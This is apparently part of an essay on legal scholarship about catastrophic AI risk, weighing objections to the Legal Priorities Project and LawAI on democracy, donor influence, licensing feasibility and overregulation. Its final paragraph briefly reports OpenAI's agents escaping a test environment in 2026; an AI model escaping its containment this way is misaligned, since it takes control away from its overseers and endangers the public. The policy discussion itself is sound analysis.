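This is a good answer if the 20 cases really are ties. Some philosophers, most famously Ronald Dworkin, deny that law has ties, and a judge who cares about the future might be too quick to find them. Judges would also have to know which ruling is better for the future. Bublitz and Winter suggest an expert council for this and, until one exists, would have courts follow bodies such as the UN's climate panel. But experts agree much less about AI than about climate change, and a ruling that slows an AI developer might prevent a disaster or delay a cure.

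Bertram's approach gives judges less power, but his exception is wider than it looks. Human extinction would end all democratic choice, so a plaintiff could plausibly invoke the exception in almost any case about very advanced AI.

Legislatures face a related problem. Oren Perez, another contributor to Verfassungsblog, points out that people are less willing to make sacrifices for a long project if later governments can abandon it. But binding those governments takes away the next generation's right to make its own choices. Some of the advocates in Bliss's study thought ordinary democracy unfair to future people, and one said that just following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible." Most of the advocates also wanted to be accountable to people alive today. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be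 more robust for institutions than for individuals, so people should give significant weight to an institution's very long-term effects when they judge it. This argument gives voters a reason to care about the future, but it doesn't justify overruling them. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the difficulty, because elected legislatures passed them and can repeal them.

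Another objection is that if future people count equally, their numbers could outweigh the rights of anyone alive today. In the Verfassungsblog symposium, Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky propose basing AI regulation on negative human rights, which are rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed. These rights already have wide international support, and they limit what a government may do for the sake of future people. They would not settle every conflict, since scanning private conversations for signs of a biological attack might protect the right not to be killed but violate the right to privacy.

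### Distraction from present harms

The most familiar complaint about work on existential risk is that it draws attention and money from existing injustices. Bliss cites critics who made this argument in newspapers after FTX collapsed. Most wrote about effective altruism in general, and Bliss thinks their view of the community was shallow and inaccurate. But his own interviews contain similar reactions. Officials asked how they could think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat," and some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals that seemed to divert attention from their people's problems.

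Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about law professors and donors, who have to divide limited time and money between the two.

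Bliss describes a program closer to what critics fear, an eleven-week fellowship that a former LPP staff member ran for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. In the organizer's final survey, the fellows rated people in the far future as most deserving of concern. Organizers' surveys tend to make their programs look good, and teachers are supposed to change minds by argument. Still, this was a real change in priorities among students whose country has urgent legal problems. The effect isn't uniform, since one participant in LPP's Summer Institute reported still studying algorithmic discrimination afterwards.

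A large effect on legal scholarship is unlikely so far. By Harrison and Mashburn's figures, the United States has about 6,000 law professors, and LawAI had 28 staff at the end of 2025. Bliss also notes that global health and poverty still received the most money from effective altruist donors in 2021 figures. The risk is greater among the young lawyers who compete for LawAI's fellowships.

Legislators have limited time too, and the states that passed frontier AI laws might have used it for something else. But in Colorado, which did weaken its protections against discrimination, the pressure to do so came from xAI, the Justice Department and business groups, none of which argued that the state should worry about extinction instead.

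### Donors and AI companies

Someone who suspects that money shapes this research can point to the Legal Priorities Project's reliance on a few large grantmakers and to the two OpenAI employees on its five-member board in 2022. The organization also offered major donors and close collaborators a private version of its review of that year, with confidential updates. This is common among nonprofits, but it makes outside scrutiny harder. Funders could also affect the work unintentionally. Money for the 2022 Summer Institute arrived only in late April, which left the staff very little time to organize it.

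LPP itself wanted to rely less on a few donors, and LawAI now says it welcomes "frank, good faith disagreement." It also says some of its alumni have taken senior jobs at AI companies. A young lawyer who wants such a job has some reason not to offend a future employer, although the same is true at any law firm with technology clients.

The published conclusions don't look like ones OpenAI would have chosen. O'Keefe, who once led a policy team at OpenAI, wants to require AI agents to follow the law where the stakes are high. Weil's proposal for punitive damages and Arnold's for mandatory incident reports would also burden AI companies.

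Authors in the same network also contradict one another, which suggests that donors are not buying particular answers. Weil received money from Open Philanthropy for his liability work, and his main opponent on strict liability is Ramakrishnan, who wrote *Law-Following AI* with O'Keefe. Bertram and Winter disagree about judges. Phillips-Robins won LPP's essay prize with an attack on the precautionary principle, which appeals to many people who worry about catastrophe.

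These authors still agree that extreme risks deserve a lot of legal attention, so we can't tell from their disputes whether funding influences that belief. Bliss reports that LPP encouraged dissent far more than the universities he knew, even about whether existential risk matters. One advocate told him that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated." He also cites *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in connection with the opposite complaint, that the community is inhospitable to certain counterarguments. Both could be true, because LPP preferred to hire senior researchers who already knew its priorities, so people who rejected its premises were less likely to be present when it invited criticism.

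A better test would be whether donors keep funding a scholar who concludes that AI catastrophe is a poor subject for legal research. Law and economics offers some reason for optimism, since moderate liberals came to dominate a field that Olin had built for other purposes. But by then the field had many positions that Olin didn't pay for, and catastrophic-risk AI law still lacks a similar number of positions that its main donors don't fund.

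### Rules that may not work

A more practical objection is that lawyers may recommend rules that nobody can carry out. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write that lawyers propose regulation that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal. The eleven authors include lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argue that each can fail to achieve what its supporters want.

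Licensing is the clearest example. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article, the government would need a dedicated agency, clear rules about who needs a license, and standards for testing models before release. Setting these up would take months, if not years. Without an agreed way to test for dangerous abilities, the agency would have to develop its tests while it was already assessing models.

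Licensing could also protect the largest companies. If a license costs $20 million in tests, legal work and delay, that is 0.1 percent of the annual budget of a company that spends $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that spends $200 million. The smaller company might give up, and the larger one would then face less competition. Stanford HAI adds that licensing could hinder useful safety research by people with fewer resources, and that many of these concerns also apply to the other three tools.

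Compute thresholds partly address this objection, but they exempt a small company only while it stays behind the leaders. If it catches up, it has to pay the $20 million just as it becomes a serious competitor. The state laws handle this better because they reserve some duties for developers with large revenues.

People who worry about catastrophe have also written about market power. In the Verfassungsblog symposium, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argue that competition regulators should look more closely at the companies that supply computing power. They expect EU competition law to remain a strong check on AI companies in many possible futures. That law could limit the advantage that a license gives incumbents, though probably only after the incumbents had benefited from it for some time.

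Guha and colleagues recommend designing rules around what regulators can actually do, rather than leaving AI unregulated. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later joined O'Keefe and Kolt in writing *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, so the criticism comes from people who want the project to succeed. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, accepts their warning that badly designed rules can be counterproductive. In response, it recommends more research on specific technical problems and more technical experts in the institutions that make and enforce the rules.

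LawAI's idea of delaying a safety law until compliance is cheap also addresses feasibility, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Experience with audits so far supports the critics, since very few of the New York City employers that Wright and colleagues checked had posted an audit.

### The charge of overregulation

Free-speech lawyers and advocates of innovation object that this work encourages too much regulation. *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that people new to public policy are proposing a federal AI agency and licenses for advanced AI before anyone understands the problem, or even knows that there is one. It describes this approach as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase borrowed from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Barthold similarly dismisses hostile superhuman AI as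 too speculative. Neither criticism singles out LPP or LawAI.

Early work by the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) gave critics some grounds for concern. In the Verfassungsblog symposium, LPP researcher Matthijs Maas argued that holding back a dangerous technology is more feasible than people assume, because many promising technologies have been delayed or abandoned in the past. LPP also planned to study whether existing law already requires developers of large language models to take safety precautions. But the study would also examine the drawbacks of imposing such duties widely, and LPP said it would get directly involved in policy only when the risk of locking in bad rules was low.

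LawAI's present position is harder to call overregulation, since Winter and Bullock advise against heavy regulation for now. The federal government has gone further in the critics' direction. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing. He had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI.

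The escape of OpenAI's agents the following month makes it hard to argue that there may be no problem. But a license required only to release a model might not have prevented the escape, because the agents got out of a test environment. The free-speech objection also remains, so supporters of licensing and compelled disclosure have to show that each rule would reduce the danger enough to justify its burden on speech.
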